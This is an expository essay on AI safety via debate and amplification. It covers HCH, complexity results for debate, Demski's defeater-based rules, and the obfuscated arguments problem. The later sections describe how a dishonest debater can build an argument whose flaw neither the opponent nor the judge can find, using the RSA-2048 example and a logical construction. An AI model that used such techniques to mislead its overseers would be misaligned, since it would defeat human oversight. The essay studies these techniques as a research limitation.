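Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate's advantage disappears if the Questioner also learns adversarially, that is, if it is rewarded for subquestions that help the Checker catch inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers. If the Answerer recommends Bali, for example, a Questioner that imitates people might ask about the weather and the price. An adversarial Questioner would look for questions that make the Answerer's replies conflict, and could learn to ask when the passport will arrive.

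With an adversarial Questioner, amplification no longer needs human questioners and so isn't limited by them. This brings its assumption about people close to that of debate. In their summary, debate assumes that lying is harder than arguing against a lie in front of a human judge, while ordinary amplification assumes that a person's questions can expose a lie to a human judge more easily than the model can keep it up.

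Whether the result still counts as amplification depends on which feature matters to the reader. Separate copies of the model can still answer the subquestions, and the Answerer can still learn from the Checker's combined answers. But training no longer approaches HCH, in which people choose their own questions. HCH seems trustworthy because well-meaning people carry out every step, a reason that doesn't apply to questions chosen by a model that is trying to win. The method now finds decompositions the way debate does, with the Questioner in Bob's role.

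The co-author described another version of amplification that is closer to debate. The model proposes two answers, a person uses subquestions to decide which is better, and the model is rewarded when the person prefers its answer. For the holiday question, the model could try pairs of destinations and learn which ones win, without dividing the list. The main remaining difference is that the model tries to answer each subquestion well, whereas a debater chooses a subanswer to support its side.

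*Synthesizing amplification and debate* proposes a continuous range of methods between amplification and debate. Two copies of a team made up of a person and a model debate each other, and the model trains on a mixture of how closely it matches what the team would say and who won. The method is amplification if it uses only the matching signal and debate if it uses only the reward for winning. Stopping every debate after the first argument also makes the method amplification.

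One commenter doubted that debate's case for honesty would still hold for the mixture. That case concerns the best strategy for two players in a zero-sum game, but here a person acts on the model's advice. The commenter compared this to advising someone on how to play rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the person dislikes paper and, when told to play it, plays rock a third of the time. To make the three moves equally likely, the adviser has to recommend paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth of the time. The advice compensates for the person's bias, so it differs from what the adviser would play alone. The proposer was not very worried, because he wanted the process to end up close to amplification.

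The 2018 argument therefore favours debate over amplification with a human questioner, or with a model that imitates one, but not over every method that breaks questions into parts and combines the answers.

### An oracle for decompositions

Harth described debate as amplification plus an oracle, an imaginary source that always supplies the best decomposition. On this view, the idealized methods differ mainly in how they find subquestions.

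Shah objected that HCH would not need an oracle because it could search through the possible decompositions itself. Amplification is meant to approximate a tree of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) people. If each person consults two others, a tree that size is 99 levels deep, so 99 perfect rounds of training would be enough. Shah guessed that imperfect learning might require a hundred times as many, which is still fewer than 10,000. He did not expect the reasoning of so many people to look like one person's, and thought something closer to brute force would be much more feasible at that scale.

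Harth agreed that HCH, taken literally, could search every decomposition. But he kept his rule against brute force because he wanted HCH to describe only what a trained model could imitate.

Even 10³⁰ people could search blindly only for short subquestions. With the same 10,000-word vocabulary as before, they could consider every seven-word subquestion (there are 10²⁸), but only one in ten billion of the ten-word subquestions. They would also have to find out whether each subquestion helps, which may take a large tree of its own. Any realistic search would have to skip most of the candidates, as a good Go player ignores most of the legal moves.

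Whether a model can imitate the search depends on the question. If people compare holiday destinations in pairs, each round of training doubles the length of the list from which the model must pick the best place. The model can do this without repeating every comparison, because destinations share features and it can learn what people like about beaches or cities. If the task is to find a factor of a number with hundreds of digits, each round doubles the range of candidates the model must search, and nobody knows a quick way to do it. Harth's objection to brute force seems right in this case.

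But the same objection applies to debaters. If Alice claims that such a number is prime, Bob can refute her by naming a factor only if he can find one. Harth's ideal debaters can search every possible explanation, which no trained model can do. If HCH may use only searches that a model could learn to imitate, a fair comparison must also limit debaters to what a model could learn to find.

Under that rule, debate keeps a smaller advantage. It covers questions where a model can learn, through practice and reward, to find useful subquestions that a person with assistants would not have suggested. Results in Go make this plausible. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, helped lead him to debate, because it showed how well a model could learn by combining search with a zero-sum game. Irving and colleagues described AlphaZero, a later program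 that learned by playing itself, as a version of debate in which the rules of Go replace the judge. The analogy gives some reason to expect that debaters can learn to argue well, but it is much weaker evidence about the judge, because the rules of Go never get the winner wrong.

### The price of letting the AI choose

A debate about 1,000 destinations can take only two statements because the debaters have already done the searching. Bob has to know the best alternative to whatever Alice proposes. In amplification, nobody in the tree has to do more than compare two places, and the model can build up its knowledge over ten rounds.

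Using two copies of the same model keeps the sides evenly matched, but it also gives them the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose both know only 900 of the 1,000 destinations, and the best is among the other 100. Alice names the best place she knows, Bob knows of none better, and the judge accepts the wrong answer even though neither debater lied. A human Questioner who forgot to ask about those 100 places would have caused the same mistake, and nothing in the record would reveal it in either case.

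Debate also gives the choice of subquestions to someone who may benefit from a bad choice. A person in amplification might overlook an important subquestion but has no reason to hide it. In the debates that Harth modelled, Alice provides the whole explanation and Bob decides only which part of it to dispute. Alice therefore designs the decomposition, and she has something to conceal if her answer is wrong.

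Suppose Alice is defending a biased hiring decision. She might say that it depends on education, experience and references, and give accurate information about all three. Bob gains nothing by disputing that information, so he has to dispute her claim that the three factors settle the matter and persuade the judge that the name on the résumé influenced the decision. He can do this because the omission is easy to describe. Barnes told Filan that a dishonest debater could also build arguments with a mistake that neither side can find.

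Amplification carries a similar risk when a model does the search. To show that people need not be experts to break up a hard problem, the co-author who discussed debate with Irving and colleagues described a simple decomposition that works for any task. The person asks the model for two solutions, generates a third at random, and keeps whichever scores best. Repeating this over many rounds does the same job as training a model by reward. He warned that both are dangerous because they can introduce optimisation for goals that nobody intended.

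Fixed rules for splitting a question can limit what a dishonest debater can choose. In the debate about primes, every split comes at the midpoint, so Alice can lie about the counts but cannot pick a division that makes the lie harder to find. This works because someone already knew a good way to divide the problem. When nobody knows one, fixing the split in advance would give up the debaters' help with decomposition, which made debate attractive.

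## What checking one disputed path establishes

In the debate about primes, the judge tests one number and draws a conclusion about sixteen. This saves the judge a lot of work, but it doesn't show that debate needs weaker assumptions about the question.

### From one number to sixteen

Alice says there are seven primes below 16, although there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob follows the error down as she keeps halving the range:

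| Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice defends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 | 4 below 8, and 3 from 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 from 8 to 11, and 2 from 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 from 12 to 13, and 1 from 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, and 15 is |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | She has no defence left |

The judge checks four additions and divides 15 by 3.

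Alice can't escape by lying somewhere else. Her total is one too high, and the judge checks that the counts for the two halves add up to it, so at least one of those counts must be wrong too. The same holds at every later split. If she pretends that 9 is prime instead, Bob follows the false counts to 9. If she claims six primes below 8 and one from 8 to 15, both counts are false and Bob can win by challenging either.

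If Alice says six and gives true counts throughout, she can't lose, because every path ends in a true statement about one number. But she can lose with the right answer if she defends it wrongly. If she splits the six into five below 8 and one above, the errors cancel, and Bob can win by disputing either half. His win proves that Alice said something false, but it doesn't prove that her answer was false.

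The steps in amplification are just as small. The person at the top only adds two counts. But the full tree contains 16 numbers to test and 15 additions, and all of them feed into the answer. If someone counts 9 as a prime, the count from 8 to 11 becomes two, the count from 8 to 15 becomes three, and the total becomes seven, unless another mistake cancels the first. If each of these 31 steps independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake is about 27%, compared with 5% for the five steps that a debate judge handles.

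That comparison overstates debate's advantage, because people's mistakes are not all random. Many people would guess that 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. There are 31 primes below 128, and a person in amplification who believes that 91 is prime will count 32. If a debate judge has the same belief, an honest Alice says 31, Bob steers the debate to 91, and the judge rules for Bob. Alice can win only if the rules allow one more step, in which she points out that 7 × 13 = 91. The judge therefore has to be right about every number that a debater might steer towards, including those that never come up.

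### Less work for the judge, but the same tree

Alice doesn't know which half Bob will dispute, so she needs a true and checkable defence for each of the sixteen paths down her tree, even though the judge will see only one.

Suppose one debater defends a good transit plan with twenty claims. The judge could easily check nineteen of them. The twentieth, about maintenance costs in thirty years, is true, but nobody can support it with an argument the judge could follow. Her opponent will dispute that claim every time, and the good plan will lose. A person in amplification who asked about maintenance costs would get no reliable answer either. Debate reduces the number of branches the judge visits, but the unvisited branches must still exist and be defensible.

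The work of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is about how little of a debate a judge needs to read, though it is easy to mistake for a result about the tree. Their main theorem is that a judge can decide a problem by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question, exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on the question's length but not its content.

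The proof has two halves:

1. Any problem in PSPACE/poly has an ordinary debate that a judge of polynomial size can decide. When that debate is over, Alice writes out the judge's own computation, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. If the computation has n³ steps, Bob's pointer to that step is about 3 log₂ n bits long.
2. In the other direction, suppose a judge reads ℓ bits, choosing each one in light of the bits before it. There are fewer than 2^ℓ places where such a judge could ever look. If ℓ is a log₂ n for some constant a, that is fewer than nᵃ places. The debaters can skip every round that the judge would never read, which leaves a debate of polynomial length, and the hint can tell the judge where to look next.

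The same counting gives a minimum. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, and choosing the bits at random can lower this by at most three. For a question of a million bits, the minimum is about 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove an upper bound that grows with the size of the judge's computation, although they also say that around 20 bits suffice however complex the problem. For the same question and a computation of n³ steps, their bound is 63 bits, which is still few.

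The paper's measure counts only what the judge reads. In the example with n³ steps, Alice would have to write 10¹⁸ bits, and Bob would have to find the one wrong step among them. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can do this, and the paper lists debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. It also leaves open what happens when nobody can see how the judge works, which is the case for a human judge. Alice can write out the judge's computation only if everyone knows what that computation is.

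The theorem also does not show whether a question can be decomposed. It applies to problems that debate can already decide, so a suitable tree already exists.

### When one path is evidence about the rest

Irving and colleagues compared a debate to a game of Go between two professionals. An amateur who couldn't evaluate any of the moves could still watch one game and conclude that the winner was probably the better player. The game is informative because both players were trying to win and knew how. A path through a debate is evidence about the whole tree under similar conditions:

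- The opponent can find a flaw if there is one.
- The opponent has to attack a specific step.
- The judge reads the last step correctly.

How confident the judge should be when no lie is found depends on the opponent's skill. Imagine a debate over about a million numbers in which the judge initially thinks Alice is as likely to be lying as not, and any lie concerns a single number. If Bob tosses a coin at each step to choose which half to dispute, he has about one chance in a million of reaching the lie. When he finds none, the probability that Alice is honest rises from 50% to 50.00002%. If Bob would find a lie nine times out of ten, it rises to 91%. The transcripts could be identical in both cases, so the judge's confidence has to come from knowing something about Bob. Even a very capable Bob may not be enough, since some arguments have flaws that neither debater can locate.

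To show what the judge must be able to read, Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob defends the lemma, and the dispute narrows until both accept three statements: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique. Alice still denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can see that she is wrong, because its uniqueness follows from the three statements she accepted.

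Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and they asked whether people can check inferences well when they are full of words those people don't understand. Barnes and colleagues' iceberg debates give a reason for doubt, because a word changed its meaning between two steps that each looked fine. Another problem arises when both debaters accept a premise that the judge disbelieves. Neither debater has a reason to dispute it, and the judge may reject a sound argument because of it.

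The proof example also shows why a debater must commit to a specific step. Alice named Lemma 23.8 as the first mistake, so once Bob has defended it, she cannot move on to Lemma 23.9. Without that commitment, she could reject one line after another until the debate ran out of time.

### Answering an argument with a rival argument

In the debate about primes, Bob must choose a half. In a freer debate, he might ignore Alice's argument and make his own, as Demski showed in the discussion of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*.

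In his example, the first player says that 2 + 2 = 4 and breaks this into three claims: 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3, and 1 + 3 = 4. The second player disputes none of them and instead offers the endless argument that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6. The first player asks which of the three claims is wrong. The second says that he doesn't know, because the mistake may be somewhere in a huge argument, but that his own argument shows there must be one. He then asks the first player to find the mistake in the second player's argument.

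If the judge allows this, the debate follows the endless tree and never uses the honest player's short, checkable one. Shah's argument that honesty wins doesn't cover this case.

Shah replied that he preferred rules that make each side go into the other's argument. Demski looked at the rules Shah had in mind and found that they allowed objections but didn't require them. They also let the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection to pursue, because the researchers who wrote them were being deliberately pessimistic. Shah then added that a player who raises no objection in effect accepts that the other side's argument would probably survive, which looks bad even if it doesn't settle the debate.

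His proposal to make the debaters explore both trees solves the arithmetic example. In the honest tree, the second player has to pick one of three true sums, and the judge checks it. In the dishonest tree, the first player disputes 2 + 3 = 6, then 2 + 4 = 7, and continues until time runs out. Only the honest tree has reached the bottom, so the judge can rule for the first player if the rules treat an unfinished argument as a failed one.

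Irving and colleagues had suggested a way to test whether an argument is too long. A debater may claim that a question can't be settled in, say, 100 steps. The two sides then play it out, one trying to finish quickly and the other trying to delay. If the side trying to finish succeeds within 100 steps, the claim was wrong. The second player in Demski's example would fail this test however well he played.

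The researcher who had worked on newer debate rules proposed a stronger procedure, in which each debater commits to an entire tree at the start and the opponent names that tree's weakest point or a branch that never reaches the bottom. This removes the limit on depth but requires debaters with unlimited computing power if the trees are very large.

Demski agreed that a requirement to explore both trees would be easy to add, but he was less willing to treat a missing objection as a concession. An honest debater might be unable to say which claim is wrong because the opponent has hidden the contradiction deep in a complicated argument. Strictly requiring debaters to rebut a specific step would then penalize the honest side, so the requirement is reasonable only if we can assume that debaters can find flaws.

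### Evidence spread over many lines

In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater can win by exposing one flaw, whereas human debating contests penalise a speaker who leaves any argument unanswered. The debate can therefore follow a single path through a large tree of arguments. Irving and colleagues worried about conclusions that rest on many pieces of weak evidence.

Suppose five independent witnesses, each right 70% of the time, agree on something that seemed as likely as not beforehand. The odds that they are correct are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. Bob can truthfully say that any one of the witnesses is often mistaken, and a judge who considers only that objection may reject a conclusion that is almost 99% certain.

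Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state how confident they are in each point. If Alice says that each witness is 70% reliable, Bob gains nothing by showing that one of them is fallible. He has to show that she overstated the figure, or that the witnesses all heard the story from the same person. To assess the second objection, the judge needs to understand why independence matters when combining evidence. Irving and colleagues thought their approach worked perfectly when the pieces combine by a simple operation like addition, but they were unsure about other cases and wanted experiments.

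*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case between addition and free judgement. Alice supports a claim by saying that most papers in a field are correct and agree with it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says 66 support her. If the majority is against her, at most 49 support her, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of exposing a falsehood. Eleven picks raise this above 95%, even if he has no idea beforehand which papers are bad.

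If Alice says that 50 of the 99 support her, a single false one is enough to overturn the majority. A random pick may have only a one in 50 chance of finding it, and Bob must check all 50 to be certain. Checking one path therefore establishes much more about a claim with a wide margin than about one with a narrow margin, and Li and colleagues built a debate protocol around this difference. One path also establishes less as the tree gets deeper. If Bob has a one in four chance of following the lie at each level, he has a one in 64 chance of following it down three levels, so he needs many repetitions.

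Amplification needs every subanswer to be right when it counts primes, but it can tolerate some errors when it takes a vote with a wide margin. Suppose 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, and the assistants in amplification wrongly reject 16 of them. The person still counts 50 papers, a majority, and gives the right answer. Debate can be less tolerant of errors in such cases. An honest Alice who is wrong about one of her 66 papers can lose if Bob finds the error and the rules make her answer for every claim, unless she is allowed to state her confidence instead of a flat yes or no.

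Irving and colleagues described a further difficulty, which they left unsolved, that arises when a debate is about a simulation with random noise in every step. Alice might simulate a month of passengers on a new train line and choose the noise so that every day comes out in the top tenth of what is plausible. No single day would look suspicious, so Bob would have no false step to attack, even though thirty such days in a row would happen by chance only once in 10³⁰ simulations. Bob might point to the monthly total, which should be closer to the average, but Irving and colleagues doubted that such a clue always exists. Bob could also present another plausible simulation with a very different result, though a dishonest debater could use the same trick against a fair one.

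### A case for debate without a tree

Demski thought debate might work even for questions that nobody can break into parts. He started from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that if a future would violate a person's values, there is some way to explain to that person why. Demski extended this to arguments. He proposed that every bad argument has a defeater, meaning an explanation of why it is bad, and that any bad defeater has a defeater too.

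This assumption requires anything misleading Alice says to have a flaw that Bob can explain. It doesn't involve subquestions, so Alice doesn't need a complete tree behind her answer. One commenter noted that the judge must also see that Bob's explanation applies to the argument in question.

Demski's rules differ from those of ordinary debate. The judge scores each reply as it comes, assuming nobody will refute it. A player who seems to refute the previous statement gains one point, and the refuted player loses two. Either player may concede, and the debate may end after any turn. In his example, someone finds $100 and asks what to do with it. The first AI recommends a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and recommends bringing doughnuts to work. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues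 avoid sweets. The second concedes, and each finishes on minus one.

The unequal points are meant to discourage bluffing. Suppose a refuted player can give a false but convincing reply, which earns one point but which the opponent will expose unless the debate ends first. Let p be the probability that the debate ends first. If a player loses one point for being refuted, the bluff gains 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, so it is always worthwhile. If the player loses two, the average is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative whenever p is below one half.

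Demski accepted that, on this argument, debate might be less powerful. He imagined an AI proposing a route through many cities to a person who could easily add up the distances. The AI calls the route "peaceful" and "democratic", and the person approves it without doing the sum. Another AI can point this out and correct the mistake. The extra rounds protect the judge from manipulation, but they don't extend what the judge could verify without being manipulated. In complexity-theory terms, this gives NP rather than PSPACE.

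Debate reaches PSPACE only if the judge accepts large claims because nobody disputed them, such as Alice's claim that there are four primes below 8. Demski thought this was unreasonable early in training, when the debaters are still unreliable. The researcher who had worked on newer rules replied that without such trust, finding one good answer with an exponentially large explanation could take an exponential number of debates. Demski proposed training debaters first on arguments that the judge can assess in one step, then letting the judge consult them while judging harder debates, and repeating the process. This brings back decomposition, because the judge hands out smaller questions and relies on the answers.

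### What Demski and Shah conceded

Shah first thought that Demski's assumption implied weak factored cognition, the version that says a checkable tree exists. He proposed supporting an answer with a tree built from the best objection to it, the best reply to that objection, and so on. The judge can check whether each reply works, but not whether each objection was the best one available. Shah suggested that the judge could assume that it was if the debaters played optimally.

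Demski answered that this gave the judge an oracle for optimal play. He also pointed out that a true answer, such as one about Plato's lunch, may have no argument in its favour, so an assumption about bad arguments could not guarantee a tree for every correct answer. Shah conceded that Demski's assumptions did not seem to imply weak factored cognition. The defeater argument is therefore a different case for debate from the usual one.

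Shah had observed that the penalty for being refuted also falls on honest players. Suppose the first player lies and the second sees why the claim is false. The second player gains one point for exposing the lie but loses two if the first then finds a convincing false reply. If this happens with probability q, the second player expects 1 − 2q, and does better by keeping quiet if q is above one half. Demski conceded that q would have to be below one half in every case, and called this "a pretty high bar".

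Demski worried that ordinary win-or-lose scoring would lead a losing player to keep making false replies, because the last speaker would win and each player had an even chance of speaking last. Shah answered that this strategy fails if honest arguments eventually leave the opponent with nothing convincing to say. If that point always comes before the debate ends, the honest player gets the last word and honesty is the only equilibrium. So Demski's approach still needs chains of objections to end, even though it doesn't need a tree of subquestions.

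In the worst case, every argument, good or bad, has a convincing rebuttal. Shah argued that no scoring rule based on the judge's opinion could then make honesty the only equilibrium. The players can learn from the game only that any statement can be attacked, not which statements are true. He expected the second player either to concede at once or to join an exchange of rebuttals that the last speaker wins. Demski agreed, and admitted he had always assumed that a clever enough opponent could find a convincing attack on anything.

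False rebuttals might still exist but be harder to find than true ones. Training might then settle on honesty even though perfect players would have no reason to prefer it. Demski suggested that a model which had learned to be honest might stay honest, because to lie well it would have to "invent the whole art of lying in one gradient descent step", that is, in one small adjustment during training. Shah agreed that a difference in difficulty could support debate in practice. Demski thought it would be hard to become confident that such a difference exists, and said he trusted debate somewhat less after the discussion. Another commenter suspected that false rebuttals are the easier ones to find, because explaining what is wrong with a misleading argument often takes longer than making it.

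## How a debater can hide a flaw that nobody can find

In December 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose flaw neither side can find. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but cannot say which step to reject. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They had no fix and thought it might limit amplification as well as debate.

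### The physics debates

The problem emerged from debates between people who knew more physics than the judges, much as a future model might know more than its overseers. They argued about questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful reasoning but little mathematics. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target high so that honesty would have a clear advantage, not one that only a statistical test could detect.

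Early debates in free text did not work reliably, even with bright, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. Workers from online platforms judged poorly, partly because they were inattentive. The team therefore screened judges with a short test that required them to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics condition ensured that judges would find the much harder debate questions difficult.

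The researchers then changed the rules to deal with each failure they found. To stop debaters from dodging questions, the researchers made them state separate claims that the opponent could object to one at a time. To stop a debater from changing what a word meant, as in the iceberg debates, they added cross-examination, which let the opponent question a copy of that debater from earlier in the debate. The copy would not know how the dispute had developed. Since nobody can copy a person, in one version for human debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part answered instead.

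These changes did not eliminate obfuscated arguments. Barnes had run into an early case in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She believed that without friction the jets must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and so a longer jet. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument, but would then have been weighing two large arguments against each other, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

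By late 2020, Barnes and Christiano had written complete trees of this kind for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches they could not tell which half contained the mistake, and they knew no easy way to find it other than checking every node. As far as they could tell, they could build such a tree for every physics question they had been studying.

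Barnes and Christiano also drew partial trees for honest arguments. These were large too, with around 30 nodes when less than half of the tree had been expanded. The two sides barely disagreed at the leaves, where the widest gap was between about 100% and 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to rule for the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. An honest tree for a puzzle about three icebergs had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. It also contained a claim that the honest debater would probably have lost if the debate had gone there.

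The team did not measure how often obfuscated arguments beat an honest debater, or systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes told AXRP, Filan's podcast, that the researchers had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them". She felt pessimistic about the problem but did not think the work should necessarily convince other people of it. The examples show what experienced debaters could produce when they tried, but they are weak evidence of how often the tactic would succeed.

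### Two arguments that look the same to a judge

Barnes and Christiano defined an obfuscated argument by setting it beside an honest argument that they could not tell apart from it:

| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is false | The conclusion is true |
| Flaws | A few, which are enough to make it invalid | None, though a few would be enough |
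| Size | Too large for a random search to find a flaw | Too large for a random search to find a flaw |
| The debater defending it says | Every step is very likely to be right | Every step is very likely to be right |
| The debater attacking it says | There is a flaw somewhere, but I don't know where | There is a flaw somewhere, but I don't know where |
| Checking one step shows | It is almost always correct | It is always correct |

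The honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there had been one. That claim may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it is true. The honest debater may also know it only from having seen many similar arguments, which the judge cannot check.

The judge therefore needs a policy for long arguments in which nobody has pointed to a flaw. If the judge accepts them, obfuscated arguments will be accepted too, and debate will no longer be sound (it won't reliably defeat wrong answers). Rejecting them makes debate incomplete, because true answers that have no shorter defence will also be rejected.

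### Proving that RSA-2048 has no factors

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Nobody has published the primes. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor, so both debaters can know that RSA-2048 has smaller factors even though neither can name one.

Bob, who is honest, reports that such a test says the number is not prime. He supports the test with a proof in two parts: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it says that a number is not prime. Alice says that the number is prime. She picks a number X and makes two claims:

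1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X, apart from itself.

At least one of these claims is false, and Alice chooses X so that neither debater has any reason to suspect one more than another. She can simplify the argument by considering only numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, since every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. RSA-2048 has exactly one prime factor in that range, so exactly one of her claims is then false.

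Bob can say only that one of Alice's two claims must be wrong. If he always knew which half to dispute, he could find the factor in about 1,024 halvings, so anyone who could reliably refute Alice this way could also factor RSA-2048. The same argument about a small number would fail at once. If Alice said that 8,051, whose square root is just under 90, has no prime factor up to 44 and none from 45 to 89, Bob would point to 83.

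Alice can also copy Bob's reply by saying that one of the two parts of his proof must be wrong, although she doesn't know which. If the debaters keep expanding either argument, they end at a statement that one of them calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. That statement is always correct in Bob's proof, and in Alice's argument it is false only if the debate happens to land on the factor.

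Barnes and Christiano did not believe that this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look so different. Bob might persuade the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The judge could then treat Alice's failure to name a mistake as evidence that there isn't one, without concluding anything from Bob's failure to name a factor. One commenter asked why the judge couldn't just check all of Bob's proof, and Barnes agreed on AXRP that the proof would not be very long. The problem is harder when the honest argument is also long and unfamiliar, since even mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

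### Building an obfuscated argument from logic

Barnes and Christiano also gave a construction that works for any false statement F. Alice picks a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, is as likely to be true as false. She then argues:

- 1: A is true.
- 2: If A, then F.

Together, these claims imply F, which is false. In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if A is true, claim 2 is false. If A is false, claim 1 is false and claim 2 is true. Either way, exactly one claim is false, and Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

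Alice defends both claims in the same way, using two more statements, B and C, that are also as likely to be true as false:

- 1.1: If B, then A.
- 1.2: If claim 1.1 is true, then A.
- 2.1: If C, then claim 2.
- 2.2: If claim 2.1 is true, then claim 2.

The truth of A, B and C determines which of the four leaves is false:

| A | B | C | False leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | Either | 1.1 |
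| False | False | Either | 1.2 |
| True | Either | True | 2.1 |
| True | Either | False | 2.2 |

For example, suppose A and B are both false. Then claim 1.1 is true, because an "if" statement with a false first part is always true. Claim 1.2 says that A follows from claim 1.1, but claim 1.1 is true and A is false, so claim 1.2 is the false leaf.

If A, B and C are independent, each leaf has a one in four chance of being the false one. Another round gives eight leaves, and ten rounds give 1,024, still with only one false leaf. Every inference in the tree is valid, so the judge will find nothing wrong by checking whether each pair of claims supports the claim above it.

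A judge would still become suspicious if A had nothing to do with the question, for example if a debater tried to settle a puzzle about icebergs by appealing to a distant digit of pi. Barnes and Christiano's recipe for ordinary debates therefore uses a subclaim that an honest debater might plausibly make. The subclaim should be likely to be true if Alice's answer is right, have about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong, and be substantial enough to help her case if the judge assumes it. After many repetitions, either Alice is defending something true or the judge has let her assume a set of relevant falsehoods that make a false conclusion easy to defend.

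### Why checking at random fails

If one leaf in a tree of 1,024 is false, a debater who chooses branches at random has one chance in 1,024 of reaching it. Checking 100 different leaves finds the flaw less than 10% of the time, and a 90% chance of finding it requires checking 922. If the judge starts out undecided, finding 100 correct leaves raises the probability that the argument is sound only from 50% to about 53%.

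Letting the debaters state probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Barnes and Christiano imagined a dishonest debater who says that a claim is 99.99% likely when the honest estimate is 98%. Such a claim is true 98% of the time, so a judge who rewards whichever prediction was closer to the outcome will usually prefer the dishonest debater. They therefore proposed scoring rules that favour accurate probabilities on average.

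Suppose each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, Bob should say that each leaf is about 99.9% likely to be true. If Alice says 99.99%, she beats him by about 0.0009 at each of the 1,023 true leaves and loses by about 2.3 at the false one. Over the whole tree, Bob gains 2.3 on Alice and loses 0.9. But his entire gain comes from the false leaf, and training might run a thousand debates on the question before reaching it. The judge would also need to be accurate to within a fraction of a percent, or ordinary human error would outweigh the difference in scores.

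Barnes and colleagues showed in 2019, using a counting problem, that an argument can contain many flaws and still be hard to refute. The same difficulty arises in the debate about primes. There are 82,025 primes below 2²⁰, which is a little over a million, but Alice says there are 82,041. Both debaters have looked up the right total, but they can count exactly only in ranges of up to 64 numbers and have only estimates for longer ranges. Alice estimates the count for each half and raises both figures slightly so that they add up to her false total. Bob's estimates are no better than hers, so he has to guess which half to dispute.

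After 14 guesses the debate reaches one of 16,384 ranges that the debaters can count. Suppose 16 of Alice's counts are one too high and the rest are right. Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching one of the wrong counts, even though he knew from the start that her total was 16 too high.

Random checks work much better when a conclusion can survive a few errors, such as one based on a majority of 66 papers out of 99. But in the honest physics arguments, an error at any one of many nodes could undermine the whole argument.

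### What remains of the PSPACE result

One path is evidence about a whole tree only if the opponent can find a flaw when there is one, and in an obfuscated argument he can't. Bob still attacks a specific step and the judge still reads it correctly, but the judge wrongly concludes that the tree is sound. To expose the flaw, Bob has to know which branch is false at every level, as well as knowing that Alice's answer is false.

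Irving and colleagues assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power when they proved that debate reaches PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues made the same assumption when they later used cross-examination to extend the result to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. But they hoped that real models, though limited, would have clever ways of representing a problem, so that debaters could write out only the relevant parts of an enormous tree for the judge.

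Barnes and Christiano came to see this hope as "overly optimistic". They argued that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA (Merlin-Arthur). One debater, as Merlin, writes out a complete argument, and the judge, as Arthur, checks it.

An argument in MA can still be far too long for an unaided person to check. A model trained to imitate human checking could read a million steps and look for errors in all of them, but the debaters would have to write out every step instead of following one short path through the argument.

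The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* formalizes this loss. It assumes that debaters have a heuristic that takes one step to answer questions that would take a person many. Suppose Alice solves a problem with 1,000 uses of the heuristic, and each answer would take 1,000 steps to justify to a person. Writing out every justification would take a million steps. In a debate, Alice lists her 1,000 answers, Bob disputes one, and she expands only that one, for a total of about 2,000 steps.

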